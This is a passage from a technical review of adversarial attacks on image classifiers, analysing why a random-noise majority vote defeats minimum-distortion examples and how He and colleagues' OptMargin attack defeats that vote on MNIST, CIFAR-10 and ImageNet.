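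The pictures also show the high-distortion versions of the attack. Setting κ to 20 for every image gives an average L2 distortion of about 3.4, and setting α to 1 gives up to 4.0, whereas the combined attack needs 2.65 with a target and 1.58 without one. An untargeted perturbation of 1.35 is enough to fool the undefended network, and it is unlikely that the digits are generally readable at 1.35 but unrecognizable at 1.58.

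The claim about changed labels is very weak for CIFAR-10. An L2 distortion of 0.26 is an RMS distortion of about 1.2 levels out of 255, which is too small to make any viewer mistake a deer for a horse.

On colour images, the argument therefore depends on detecting attacks by some other means. The conference version of the paper relied on this argument so heavily that it left out the high-confidence attack, citing Meng and Chen's *MagNet* (2017), a defence that rejects strongly altered images and repairs slightly altered ones. In November 2017, a month before the conference, Carlini and Wagner got past MagNet at least 99% of the time with only slightly more distortion than they needed against an undefended network (*MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, 2017).

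## Why the vote undoes minimum-distortion examples

The vote's success depends on the shape of the decision boundary as well as on how close adversarial examples lie to it, which is the reason Cao and Gong give. An example just inside the wrong region has the true class's region on one side and more of the wrong region on the other. The shape of the boundary determines which side most of its randomly perturbed copies land on.

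### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat near the example, which lies at a depth t past it. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a copy back. Let u be that part, with positive values leading deeper into the wrong region. A copy returns to the true class's region if u is below −t. With symmetric noise, this is as likely as u being above t, so its probability is at most one half. The wrong class therefore gets at least half the votes, however small the depth. This means the vote has the same boundary as the network, and an attacker needs no larger perturbation to beat it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) makes the same point about Gaussian noise, which leaves a linear classifier's boundary unchanged.

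Sampling requires a slightly larger perturbation, because an example that holds 50.1% of the cube can lose the vote by chance. To win 99% of votes that each sample 1,000 points, it must hold about 53.7% of the cube. If u is roughly normal with standard deviation s, that takes a depth of 0.09s, which is less than 1% of the length of an average Carlini-Wagner perturbation at Cao and Gong's settings.

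If the boundary were flat, the vote on a κ = 0 example would be close to a coin toss. But in the tests by He and colleagues, the vote returned the true label for 95% of these examples on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, asymmetric noise may be part of the explanation. Suppose an attack raises a background pixel from 0 to a, where a is at most 0.3. In random copies of the original image, that pixel averages 0.15. In copies of the adversarial example, it ranges from 0 to a + 0.3 and averages 0.15 + a/2. The average copy therefore contains only half of the attacker's change, whatever the shape of the boundary. The same is true of white pixels that an attack darkens. On CIFAR-10, where r = 0.02, clipping affects only values within about five levels of black or white, so the explanation there must be mostly geometric.

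### A thin region

Now let the wrong class occupy only a slab between two parallel flat boundaries, with the true class on both sides. Let w be half the slab's width, and let the noise across it be Gaussian with standard deviation s. The safest place for an adversarial example is the middle, where the share of copies that stay inside is 2Φ(w/s) − 1. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share exceeds one half only if Φ(w/s) is above 0.75, which means

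w > 0.674s.

In a slab thinner than this limit, the wrong class cannot win a majority at any point, however far the attacker pushes. If a third class lies on the far side, the wrong class only needs more votes than each neighbouring class separately, and the limit falls to 0.43s. Above the limit, the slab's thickness soon stops mattering. At w = s, a depth of 0.07s is already enough for the wrong class to win.

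For Cao and Gong's noise, s is 0.173 on MNIST and 0.0115 on CIFAR-10. A slab in which no example can win the vote would have to be thinner than 0.23 on MNIST and 0.016 on CIFAR-10, about a tenth of the length of the perturbation that led into it. Most wrong regions are probably much thicker than this in the direction of the perturbation. When Cao and Gong doubled the L2 perturbations on MNIST, the images moved about 2 units further, and 64% of them then beat the vote.

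A region can still lose the vote if it is slightly narrow in many directions at once. If its half-width is 2s in one direction, only 4.6% of the copies fall outside it in that direction. With fifteen independent directions like that, fewer than half of the copies stay inside. A curved boundary has a similar effect.

### A curved boundary

Let the boundary bend around the wrong class, as the surface of a ball bends around its inside. Take the boundary point nearest to the example as the origin. Let z measure the distance from there into the wrong region, and let y₁, y₂ and so on measure distances along the boundary. Near the origin the boundary is approximately the surface

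z = ½(k₁y₁² + k₂y₂² + …),

where kᵢ is the curvature in direction i, the inverse of the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary there. The wrong class holds the points above this surface.

An example at depth t starts at z = t. The noise moves it by u along z and by yᵢ in each sideways direction, so a copy stays in the wrong region if

t + u > ½(k₁y₁² + k₂y₂² + …).

Each yᵢ has variance s². In n dimensions with average curvature k, the right-hand side therefore averages k·n·s²/2 (strictly, with n − 1 in place of n). If many directions contribute, the sum stays close to this average. Since u is symmetric around zero, the wrong class wins a majority only if

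t > k·n·s²/2.

The left-right symmetry that protected the attacker at a flat boundary no longer helps. A step to the left and an equal step to the right both bring the copy closer to the edge of the wrong region, so their effects add up.

A ball of radius R, where k = 1/R, provides a check on the formula. A copy lies at a squared distance of about (R − t)² + n·s² from the centre. For small t, this is less than R² when t exceeds roughly n·s²/(2R), which agrees with the formula. If s√n is larger than R, even copies of the centre land outside the ball, and the class wins the vote nowhere. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) proves similar results for Gaussian noise, showing that a bounded region shrinks when the noise is large and that a ball-like region vanishes at a lower noise level as the dimension grows.

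The formula assumes that the parabolic shape holds as far out as the noise reaches, that only one other class is nearby, and that clipping is negligible. It also assumes that the curvature is spread over many directions. If it were all in a single direction, the depth needed under Gaussian noise could fall to about 45% of the formula's value.

### Short aimed steps and long random ones

The mean squared length of the noise is n·s², where n is the number of pixel values and s is the standard deviation of the noise in each. Uniform noise of radius r has a standard deviation of r/√3, so the noise vector has an L2 length of about 4.85 on MNIST and 0.64 on CIFAR-10, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and clipping ignored. Cao and Gong's targeted L2 perturbations had average lengths of 2.01 on MNIST and 0.192 on CIFAR-10. The noise is therefore about 2.4 times as long as the perturbation it undoes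 on MNIST, and about 3.3 times as long on CIFAR-10.

The gap between the size of the noise and the size of the perturbation is much wider on ImageNet. He and colleagues tested the vote there with r = 0.02 on 450 validation images, and the noise was about 22 times as long as the average OptBrittle perturbation. The vote correctly labeled 64% of the OptBrittle examples and 66% of the clean images.

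The random noise is nearly perpendicular to the adversarial perturbation, so adding it does not reverse that perturbation. A noisy copy of an MNIST adversarial example lies about √(2.01² + 4.85²) = 5.25 from the original image, compared with 2.01 for the adversarial example itself. The noisy copy gets the right label because it lands in a different part of the true class's region.

A random vector in n dimensions has about 1/√n of its length along any one direction. On CIFAR-10, where the noise has length 0.64, only about 0.012 of that points towards or away from the boundary. For a clean image, this is 6% of the distance covered by an aimed perturbation of 0.192, so the label does not change. For an example on the boundary, the part of the noise parallel to the boundary also matters, because the boundary curves over that distance.

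Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved theorems comparing aimed and random noise. Their attacker can search only a random subspace, with m of the d dimensions. If the boundary is flat, the direction of the shortest perturbation has a component of length about √(m/d) in that subspace. The attacker therefore needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted minimum. Purely random noise is the case m = 1, where the factor is of order √d. A second theorem extends the result to curved boundaries if the maximum curvature times the minimum distance is below roughly 0.2·m/d.

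They tested the prediction on 1,000 images for each of four networks, covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For m down to d/100, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs only about ten times the minimum distortion, which means that mostly random noise can fool a network if the attacker aims it slightly.

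In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found that moving an image in any of many chosen directions can change a network's prediction. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the direction with the nearest decision boundary, then for the nearest one perpendicular to those already found, up to fifty directions. Moving the images by 0.25 along even the tenth direction cut a normally trained network's accuracy from 95% to 10%. By contrast, random noise more than twice that length left the accuracy of Cao and Gong's network unchanged.

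### How little curvature is enough

By the same approximation, if an example lies exactly on the boundary, a fraction Φ(−k·n·s/2) of its copies stays in the wrong region. The table gives this fraction for several radii of curvature, 1/k, and the depth the example would need to win the vote.

| Radius of curvature | CIFAR-10: copies in wrong region | CIFAR-10: depth needed | MNIST: copies in wrong region | MNIST: depth needed |
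|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (flat) | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 100 | 43% | 0.002 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 30 | 28% | 0.007 | 1% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.020 | below 0.1% | 1.18 |

With a radius of curvature of 10 on CIFAR-10, the boundary departs from a flat plane by about 0.002 over the length of a typical perturbation. That bend is too small to see in a plot, yet it returns 96% of the copies to the true class. The attacker can still overcome this nearly unanimous vote against κ = 0 examples by pushing them 0.020 past the boundary, about a tenth of the perturbation's length.

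Cao and Gong's combined attack, which picks the best κ for each image, gives a rough upper limit on the boundary's curvature. Beating the vote took 0.64 more L2 distortion on MNIST and 0.08 more on CIFAR-10. If all of that extra distortion were depth past the boundary, the radii of curvature would be about 18 and 2.6. The real boundaries are probably flatter, because the attack did not optimise against the vote and must have wasted some distortion.

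The experiments by Fawzi and colleagues suggest a much flatter boundary. At m = d/100, their CIFAR-10 network needed perturbations 10% longer than a flat boundary would. If curvature accounts for the whole excess, the radius of curvature is about 600 times the shortest distance to the boundary, or about 115 for a distance of 0.192. However, their attacker could pick the least curved direction within the subspace, so the average curvature may well be higher. The networks also differ, and the estimates of the radius range widely, from 2.6 to 115, but the vote should correct an example of zero depth at either end of that range.

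At the flat end, an example needs a depth of only 0.002, about 1% of its perturbation, to win the vote. An optimiser could easily overshoot by that much. This may be why more of He and colleagues' OptBrittle examples survived the vote on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, where the same radius requires a depth of about 0.10.

### Distances and neighbouring classes in random directions

In 2018, He and colleagues moved outward from clean and adversarial images in random perpendicular directions and recorded how far they got before the label changed, and to which class. They used 1,000 directions on CIFAR-10 and 1,568 on MNIST, two for each of the 784 dimensions (positive and negative). They checked the label every 0.02 units of RMS distance on MNIST and every 2 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 interval is coarse, since the copies used in the vote lie about 2.9 levels from the image, between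 the first and second checks.

If the decision boundary were flat, an example just past it would have the true class nearby in about half of all directions. For OptBrittle examples, small perturbations in nearly every direction led back to the true class. In one example, the attack had caused a deer to be classified as a horse, and almost all the nearby boundaries led back to deer.

They also computed a purity score, the share of directions that lead to the most common neighbouring class, or to the k most common. The four kinds of image compare as follows:

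| Image | Boundary distance in random directions | Neighbouring classes |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Largest overall | Several on MNIST, fewer on CIFAR-10 |
| OptBrittle | Close to zero in most directions | Mostly one, the original class |
| OptMargin | Median above the vote's typical noise length | Mixture closer to that of benign images |
| FGSM | Larger than for OptBrittle, smaller than for benign images | Mixture closer to that of benign images |

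Even when purity is high, the vote is correct only if the dominant neighbouring class is the true class and the copies cross the boundary into it. OptMargin keeps most copies from crossing by including randomly displaced copies in its optimisation, which leaves a margin around the example in most directions. On MNIST, the original class is also less prominent among the neighbours of OptMargin examples. The differences in purity are smaller on CIFAR-10 because benign images there already have purer surroundings.

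Paiton et al. found a fault in the MNIST measurement by He et al., who clipped the displaced images to valid pixel values. Clipping changes a direction as well as its length. When Paiton et al. reproduced the procedure on 100 images, no two of the clipped directions were exactly perpendicular, and the angles between them were typically much smaller than 90 degrees. The 1,568 directions therefore sample the space around a digit unevenly. A direction and its opposite can both end up brightening the background, which weakens the comparison with a flat boundary and makes the CIFAR-10 results the better evidence here.

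### Measurements of curvature

The argument holds only if the boundary bends around the wrong class. Researchers describe the direction of the bend by the sign of the curvature, which is positive if the boundary bends around the image under study and negative if it bends away. As *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) illustrates, a boundary with negative curvature as seen from one image has positive curvature as seen from a point on the other side.

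*Classification regions of deep neural networks* examined the boundary points nearest to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, a few were large, and the negative ones outweighed the positive ones. Seen from an adversarial example, the average turned positive. The sign alone identified 97% and 94% of the original images and 96% and 93% of the perturbed ones. (The table in the paper prints the signs the opposite way round from the text.)

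The same work estimated the average curvature by sampling random directions, so its method closely resembles the vote. For a perturbed ImageNet image, the method returns the class whose boundary bends most strongly around the image. It recovered the true label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19. The perturbations came from DeepFool, which stops near the boundary. Detection became less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as large.

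The few strongly curved directions are largely the same for different images, and adversarial perturbations lie along them more than random noise does. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, a subspace of 200 shared curved directions contained 0.64 and 0.60 of the length of an adversarial perturbation, compared with 0.25 for random noise. The vote's noise therefore runs mostly along flat directions, and the wrong class loses the vote because of the average curvature over all directions.

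The curvature formula in that work is flawed because it removes the component along the gradient without first scaling the gradient to length 1. Paiton and colleagues, who criticise the same formula in a later thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli, derived their own and checked it on simple surfaces. At boundary points near 50 CIFAR-10 images, normally trained networks again tended to have negative average curvature, so correcting the formula did not change the sign. Curvature was larger in the subspaces of aimed directions than in random ones, and larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The boundary also stayed close throughout the aimed subspaces, which they take as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets or behind sharp protrusions. These results fit a gentle bend in the boundary better than a thin slab.

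*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), by contrast, concludes that boundaries are far from linear and that no hyperplane could approximate them. But it followed a network's output along lines between whole images, which are much longer than the distance the vote's noise covers. A boundary can be nearly flat within 0.64 of an image and still bend a great deal between that image and the next. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) describes the geometry near an image as approximately smooth, though not completely linear.

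A curved decision boundary can also make the vote misclassify clean images. If the boundary curves around the true class's region, noise pushes copies of the image out of it. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* reports a similar explanation for uneven accuracy across classes as the noise grows. In that explanation, images of cats lie more often in bounded, convex regions, which shrink, while images of ships lie more often in regions that expand.

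### The effect of adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues report that adversarial training flattens the boundary and moves it further away in the directions attacks aim for. In random directions, He and colleagues found that adversarial training moved the boundary further from benign images on CIFAR-10 but closer on MNIST, making benign MNIST images less robust to random noise.

Flattening could account for both results, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. A boundary that bends away from an image is farther off in random directions than a flat boundary whose nearest point is equally far away. Straightening it therefore brings it closer in those directions, even if its nearest point has moved further away. On MNIST, adversarial training raised the average OptBrittle distortion by only 20%, and the flattening may have outweighed that. On CIFAR-10, the distortion rose more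 than fourfold, which may have been too much for the flattening to offset.

The vote remained useful with adversarially trained networks, although their flatter boundaries might be expected to make it less so. It labelled 89% of the OptBrittle examples correctly on MNIST and 79% on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy on clean images was only 86%. Even a slight bend in the boundary is enough for the vote to correctly label examples that lie barely past it, and adversarial training evidently leaves that much curvature.

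## OptMargin, an attack optimised against the vote

The vote corrects examples that lie just past the decision boundary, so to beat it an attacker needs an example surrounded mostly by misclassified points. The attacker cannot search for one directly by gradient descent, because the vote has no useful gradient. Cao and Gong left designing adversarial examples that withstand random noise to future work. He and colleagues presented OptMargin, an attack designed to produce such examples, at the ICLR conference in 2018.

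### The objective

OptMargin replaces the vote with a small fixed sample of it. Twenty points travel with the image x′: the image itself and 19 copies, each displaced by its own fixed offset. Call the offsets v₁ to v₁₉, and let v₂₀ = 0 stand for the image itself. At each point the attack computes the untargeted Carlini-Wagner loss

ℓᵢ(x′) = max( Z_y(x′ + vᵢ) − max{Zⱼ(x′ + vᵢ) : j ≠ y}, −κ ),

where y is the true class. With κ = 0, ℓᵢ is the true class's lead at point i, and it drops to zero once some wrong class has caught up there. The attack minimises

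‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · (ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ₂₀(x′)).

The distance term measures only the change to the submitted image. Long offsets do not increase it, because the attacker uses them only in calculating that change.

Suppose that, partway through the search, the classifier already mislabels 12 of the 20 points. Their losses are zero, so they contribute no gradient. The other eight move the image in the direction that most reduces the sum of the true class's leads, while the distance term pulls it back towards the original. Once the classifier mislabels those eight too, only the distance term acts, and the image moves back until one point returns to the true class. If c is large enough, the search settles with one of the 20 points on the boundary and the rest beyond it. The image itself is then usually some way inside the wrong region.

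A point counts as misclassified if it gets any wrong label, so the 20 points can have several different wrong labels. This doesn't weaken an untargeted attack as long as the true class gets few votes.

### The choice of points

He et al. drew the 19 directions at random, made them perpendicular to one another, and gave every offset the same length ε. They set ε to an RMS of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which are L2 norms of 8.4 and 1.74 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. These offsets are about two and seven times as long, respectively, as the perturbations the attack produced.

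With κ set to zero, each point only has to be barely misclassified. The safety margin comes from the offsets, which place the points a known distance from the adversarial image in many directions. OptStrong instead requires a lead of 40 logits at a single point. OptMargin's margin is easier to control because ε, like the radius r of the vote, is a distance in pixel values, whereas κ is a difference in logits.

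The zero offset makes the search also target the network's prediction on the image itself, so the same example can fool both the vote and point classification.

The stated reason for using perpendicular directions, that a random perturbation is then likely to lie between the offsets, is hard to take literally. Nineteen directions span a tiny part of a space with 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and a random noise vector has only about 16% of its length in that part on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10. A better explanation is that, if the boundary's curvature is spread over many dimensions, moving a given distance in most random directions brings the image closer to the true class by a similar amount. An example that withstands 19 of these moves will then probably withstand most others.

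For stability, He and colleagues also keep the offsets fixed throughout the optimisation. New offsets at each step would change the function Adam minimises, and a binary search over c would compare trials that used different noise.

The 20 points approximate the vote less closely on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. The published objective does not restrict the displaced points to valid pixel values, so about half of each offset pushes black background pixels below zero, where Cao and Gong's vote never samples.

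### Relation to other attacks

Most parts of OptMargin already existed. He's (2018) doctoral dissertation, *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples*, presents it alongside attacks on defences that combine several classifiers or detectors. One of these defences, an ensemble of specialists, combines a network trained on all ten digits with others trained on subsets of them. It accepts a label only if every network that can give that label agrees. The attack on this ensemble sums one loss per relevant network, just as OptMargin sums one loss per point. On MNIST, the ensemble attack succeeded on every image with an average L2 distortion of 3.87, only 6% more than high-confidence examples needed against a single network.

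Fooling many classifiers at once takes so little extra distortion partly because their weaknesses overlap. He also tested three detectors of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and found that 96% of the examples made to evade one detector also evaded another, although the figure was only 18% for the pair with the least overlap. Evading all three raised the L2 distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. OptMargin's 20 classifiers have far more in common than these detectors, since all 20 are the same network applied to displaced copies of one image.

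Carlini and Wagner had already used fixed random draws in 2017 to attack a defence by Feinman and colleagues that relies on dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, so the output varies from run to run.

Expectation over transformation, which Athalye et al. published in 2018, is more general than OptMargin. The attacker usually draws new random changes at every step, which makes the gradients noisier than with fixed offsets. With OptMargin's fixed offsets, however, an example could fool the classifier at the 20 chosen points and still fail to fool a vote over the rest of the cube. He et al. report no comparison of the two methods, but they tested their examples on votes with fresh random points, which would have exposed this problem.

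### Success and distortion

The main experiments used two networks per dataset with the same architecture, one trained normally and one trained on PGD examples. The PGD training allowed L∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8 levels on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the average RMS distortion of the successful examples, followed in brackets by the share of images on which the attack succeeded. Success is measured under point classification, before any vote.

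| Network | OptBrittle | OptMargin | OptStrong | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.0732 (100%) | 0.158 (100%) | 0.214 (100%) | 0.219 (91%) |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.0879 (100%) | 0.168 (100%) | 0.391 (28%) | 0.221 (6%) |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.824 (100%) | 1.13 (100%) | 2.86 (100%) | 8.00 (82%) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 3.83 (100%) | 4.08 (100%) | 37.4 (73%) | 8.00 (36%) |

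OptMargin's distortion lies between OptBrittle's and OptStrong's on all four networks. On the adversarially trained ones, OptStrong often fails because no perturbation it finds gives a lead of 40 logits. Its low success rate is weak evidence of how hard those images are to misclassify, since the software He et al. used returns nothing if the lead falls short, even when it has found an example with a smaller one. He et al. acknowledge that an intermediate κ would have improved both the success rate and the distortion but made the examples less robust.

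### Accuracy under the vote

He et al. then classified the examples by a vote over 100 random points, using Cao and Gong's radii. The table gives the percentage labelled correctly, so a low figure means a successful attack. Each cell gives the accuracy of the vote, then that of point classification.

| Images | MNIST, normal | MNIST, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, normal | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
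|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99, 99 | 100, 100 | 93, 96 | 86, 86 |
| OptBrittle | 95, 0 | 89, 0 | 71, 0 | 79, 0 |
| OptMargin | 1, 0 | 10, 0 | 5, 0 | 5, 6 |
| FGSM | 16, 9 | 54, 94 | 16, 17 | 55, 55 |

On the normally trained networks, the vote recovers the true label of most OptBrittle examples, but of only 1% of OptMargin examples on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. With only 100 images per dataset, the true rates for OptMargin could be as high as about 5% on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10, still far below the rates for OptBrittle. The sample is too small to show that the vote resists OptMargin better on one dataset than on the other.

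The vote lowers accuracy most on the adversarially trained MNIST network, where point classification labels 94% of the FGSM images correctly and the vote only 54%. Adversarial training prepared that network for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and FGSM uses the full 0.3. The vote then adds up to 0.3 more, so a pixel can change by twice the training limit. This could explain the drop in accuracy, though the paper does not test it.

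The table omits OptStrong because He and colleagues dropped it from their later experiments, citing its high distortion and low success rate. On normally trained networks, however, it had succeeded every time, and on MNIST its distortion was only 1.4 times OptMargin's. Their results therefore do not directly show how high-confidence examples fare against the vote on the same networks. Cao and Gong tested such examples against the vote on other networks, and a κ of about 20 was enough for targeted examples to win every vote on MNIST.

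In December 2019, Xugui Zhou reran He and colleagues' attack with their released code for a course project at the University of Virginia. The vote labelled 4% and 7% of the OptMargin examples correctly on the two MNIST networks, and 4.3% and 4.8% on the two CIFAR-10 networks, if the columns follow the order of the original table. The small differences from the published figures could easily be due to chance. The rerun supports the original result, but it would have reproduced any error in the released code. Sharad and colleagues provide more independent support, since they defeated the same defence in 2018 with expectation over transformation.

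### A small test on ImageNet

He and colleagues tested OptMargin on 450 ImageNet images, using an Inception-ResNet network with 1,000 classes. OptMargin's offsets had an RMS length of 8/255, which made them the same relative size as in the CIFAR-10 test. The radius of the vote also had the same relative size as in that test.

| Images | RMS distortion | Point accuracy | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
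| Clean | none | 65% | 66% |
| OptBrittle | 0.000526 | 0% | 64% |
| OptMargin | 0.00101 | 0% | 16% |
| FGSM | 0.0308 | 22% | 22% |

On ImageNet, OptMargin lowers the vote's accuracy from 66% to 16%, which makes it less effective than on the smaller datasets. Nineteen directions may be too few to represent the noise in an image with hundreds of thousands of values, but He and colleagues did not test other numbers. They describe their ImageNet results as preliminary.

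The ImageNet perturbations are also so small that saving the image could remove them. OptMargin's average change is about a quarter of one level out of 255. If the original has whole-number pixel values and the attacker must save the altered image in the same form, every change below half a level rounds to zero. The attacker would then need a larger perturbation or one designed to survive rounding. OptBrittle's average change is even smaller, about an eighth of a level, so comparing the two attacks with each other is safer than relying on either absolute figure.

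### The price of passing the vote

Dividing the average distortions gives the price of a robust example and the saving over the cruder attacks.

| Network | OptMargin ÷ OptBrittle | OptStrong ÷ OptMargin | FGSM ÷ OptMargin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 1.4 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, normal | 1.9 | not reported | 30 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 1.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
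| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 1.1 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

(The adversarially trained rows are less reliable for OptStrong and FGSM, whose averages cover only the images on which they succeeded.)

The vote roughly doubles the distortion on MNIST and ImageNet but adds only 37% on CIFAR-10, and just 7% on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

OptMargin's CIFAR-10 examples change a typical pixel value by 1.13 levels out of 255, less than half as much as the defence's own noise does. This fits poorly with Cao and Gong's argument that adversarial examples that survive the vote are conspicuous.

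The argument is stronger on MNIST, where people can see the perturbations. He et al. nevertheless judged that the original digit remained distinctly visible, at an average L2 distortion of 4.42. Cao and Gong found many of their κ = 20 images changed or hard to recognise, even though their average distortion was lower, at about 3.4. The kind of attack may explain the disagreement. Cao and Gong's images were targeted, and a perturbation that turns a 4 into a 0 tends to draw parts of a 0, while an untargeted perturbation need not draw any particular digit. Both groups also judged the images by eye, without a panel of viewers.

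The factor of 7 on CIFAR-10 overstates OptMargin's advantage over FGSM, because FGSM was run at a fixed ε of 8 on every image, even where a smaller ε would have worked. With a search over ε and the target, FGSM beat Cao and Gong's vote on every CIFAR-10 image at only 1.8 times OptMargin's distortion. Their network was easier to fool, however, so this figure understates the gap. Relative to the Carlini-Wagner minimum on each network, FGSM needed 4.0 times the minimum distortion and OptMargin 1.4 times, a ratio of about 2.9. OptMargin is still clearly better, by a factor of two or three.

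### Whether OptMargin's distortion is minimal

OptMargin minimises the distortion needed to fool the classifier at its 20 points, which is harder than winning the vote. Its offsets reach 1.7 times as far as a typical vote sample on MNIST and 2.7 times as far on CIFAR-10. The farthest a vote sample can lie from the image is at a corner of the cube. The MNIST offsets are as long as that distance, and the CIFAR-10 offsets are more than half as long again. If the boundary bends steadily, the required depth past the boundary grows with the square of the noise length, so these offsets require roughly three and seven times the depth that the vote does.

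The attack also tries to get all 20 points misclassified, but an example wins the vote if any wrong class gets more votes than the true one. At a flat boundary, winning the vote requires almost no depth past the boundary, while getting every point misclassified requires more. Each offset has a random component perpendicular to the boundary, with a standard deviation equal to the offset's RMS length. The largest of 19 such components towards the true class averages 1.84 standard deviations, and the example has to lie at least that deep for all the points to be misclassified.

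On CIFAR-10 this gives a depth of 1.84 × 8/255 = 0.058 in L2. The actual gap between OptMargin and OptBrittle was 0.067 on the normal network and 0.054 on the adversarially trained one. The close agreement is partly luck, since the calculation ignores curvature and treats all the extra distortion as depth. Even so, it suggests that most of OptMargin's extra distortion on CIFAR-10 comes from its own strictness rather than from the need to beat the vote. On MNIST the same calculation gives 0.55, against actual gaps of 2.4 and 2.2, so strictness at a flat boundary explains only about a quarter of the extra distortion. Much of the remainder may come from the bend in the boundary, which the overlong offsets exaggerate.

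The table below includes Cao and Gong's combined attack, which picks the best κ for each image, as a check. The baseline is the average L2 distortion each team needed against its undefended network. All attacks are untargeted.

| | OptMargin: baseline → vote | Ratio | Search over κ: baseline → vote | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.05 → 4.42 | 2.2 | 1.35 → 1.58 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 → 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 1.7 |

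The ratios are a better guide than the distortions because the two teams used different networks on both datasets, but their attacks and votes also differed. Cao and Gong tried all nine wrong classes for each image and included DeepFool among the candidates, while He and colleagues ran one untargeted attack. Cao and Gong's vote used 1,000 points, and their search fooled it on every image. He and colleagues tested OptMargin against a vote over 100 points, which still labelled 1% and 5% of the images correctly.

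On MNIST, the gap is probably too wide for these differences to explain. If the search over κ had the same ratio on He and colleagues' network, it would need an RMS distortion of about 0.086, little more than half of OptMargin's 0.158. On CIFAR-10, OptMargin has the lower ratio even though it is stricter, so the search over κ probably does not find the smallest distortion there either. Requiring a large logit lead at one point is an indirect way to gain distance from the decision boundary in random directions, and it can move the image further than necessary.

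An attacker could reduce the excess perturbation by running the real vote during the attack. Warren He and colleagues had taken this approach against feature squeezing, a defence that compares the network's outputs on an image and on simplified copies of it. Some copies have their colours rounded to fewer levels, which leaves no useful gradient. The attack therefore optimised without the rounding, tested intermediate images with it, and kept the successful one closest to the original. An OptMargin attacker could do the same with the vote, or shrink a finished example's perturbation until the vote is about to change. Ten steps of binary search would locate that point to within a thousandth of the perturbation's original length. Warren He and colleagues report neither refinement for OptMargin.

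An example that fools both the vote and point classification needs at least the minimum distortion required to fool point classification alone, which OptBrittle approximates. Even a perfect attack of this kind could therefore reduce OptMargin's distortion by only about 54% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, or by more if OptBrittle's distortion is above the minimum.

The strictness of the attack depends on when its search over c accepts an example. He and colleagues describe the aim as fooling the entire ensemble, but neither the paper nor the dissertation states whether the network must misclassify all 20 points, most of them or only the image itself. Some results are hard to reconcile with the strictest rule. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, point classification labelled 6% of the OptMargin examples correctly, although the attack's reported success rate was 100%. The image is one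 of the 20 points, so an example misclassified at all of them could not have been labelled correctly. In Zhou's rerun, the normal CIFAR-10 network labelled 4.2% of the examples correctly, and it had classified all the original images correctly. The rule may have been looser than the description implies, or the accuracy tables may include images on which the attack failed. If the rule was looser, the calculation for a flat boundary would overstate the depth that OptMargin needs.

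All these uncertainties concern how much smaller the perturbations could be. Perturbations of the published size already defeat the vote on nearly every image in the two main datasets, and any improvement to the attack would make the vote look weaker.

### Cost and the defender's options

OptMargin computes 20 losses per step, compared with one for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. Four rounds of up to 1,000 steps therefore require up to 80,000 forward and backward passes per image. The slowest case, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, took about 8 minutes per image on a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card from 2016. At that rate, 100 images take more than 13 hours.

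He and colleagues point out that the attacker's work grows by a factor of 20 and the defender's by a factor of 100, each relative to its usual workload. A single attack still needs far more computation than a single vote, but the attacker only has to process the images worth attacking, while the defender has to run the vote on every image that arrives.

A defender could respond with a larger cube, since the radii in these tests had not been tuned to the networks under attack. The CIFAR-10 radius was already larger than Cao and Gong's rule for choosing r would allow, because it reduced clean accuracy somewhat. On MNIST clean accuracy did not change, so there may have been room for a larger radius. For typical samples to reach as far as OptMargin's offsets, r would have to rise from 0.3 to about 0.52 on MNIST and from 5 to about 14 levels on CIFAR-10. The extra length of these offsets helps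 the attacker, because the same examples may still succeed against a moderately larger cube, or one whose radius the attacker has guessed wrongly.

An attacker who knows the new radius can also lengthen the offsets and run the attack again. The larger radius would increase the distortion, but the vote would also get more clean images wrong. The experiments by He and colleagues used only one radius per dataset, so they do not show how quickly the distortion or the number of errors would grow.

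## Gaussian smoothing and the certified limits on small perturbations

Randomised smoothing can prove that a majority vote is robust to small perturbations, which testing against more attacks cannot do because somebody may always find a better attack. The vote is taken over noisy copies of the image, usually with Gaussian noise, and each prediction comes with a certified radius. No perturbation smaller than this radius can change the winning class.

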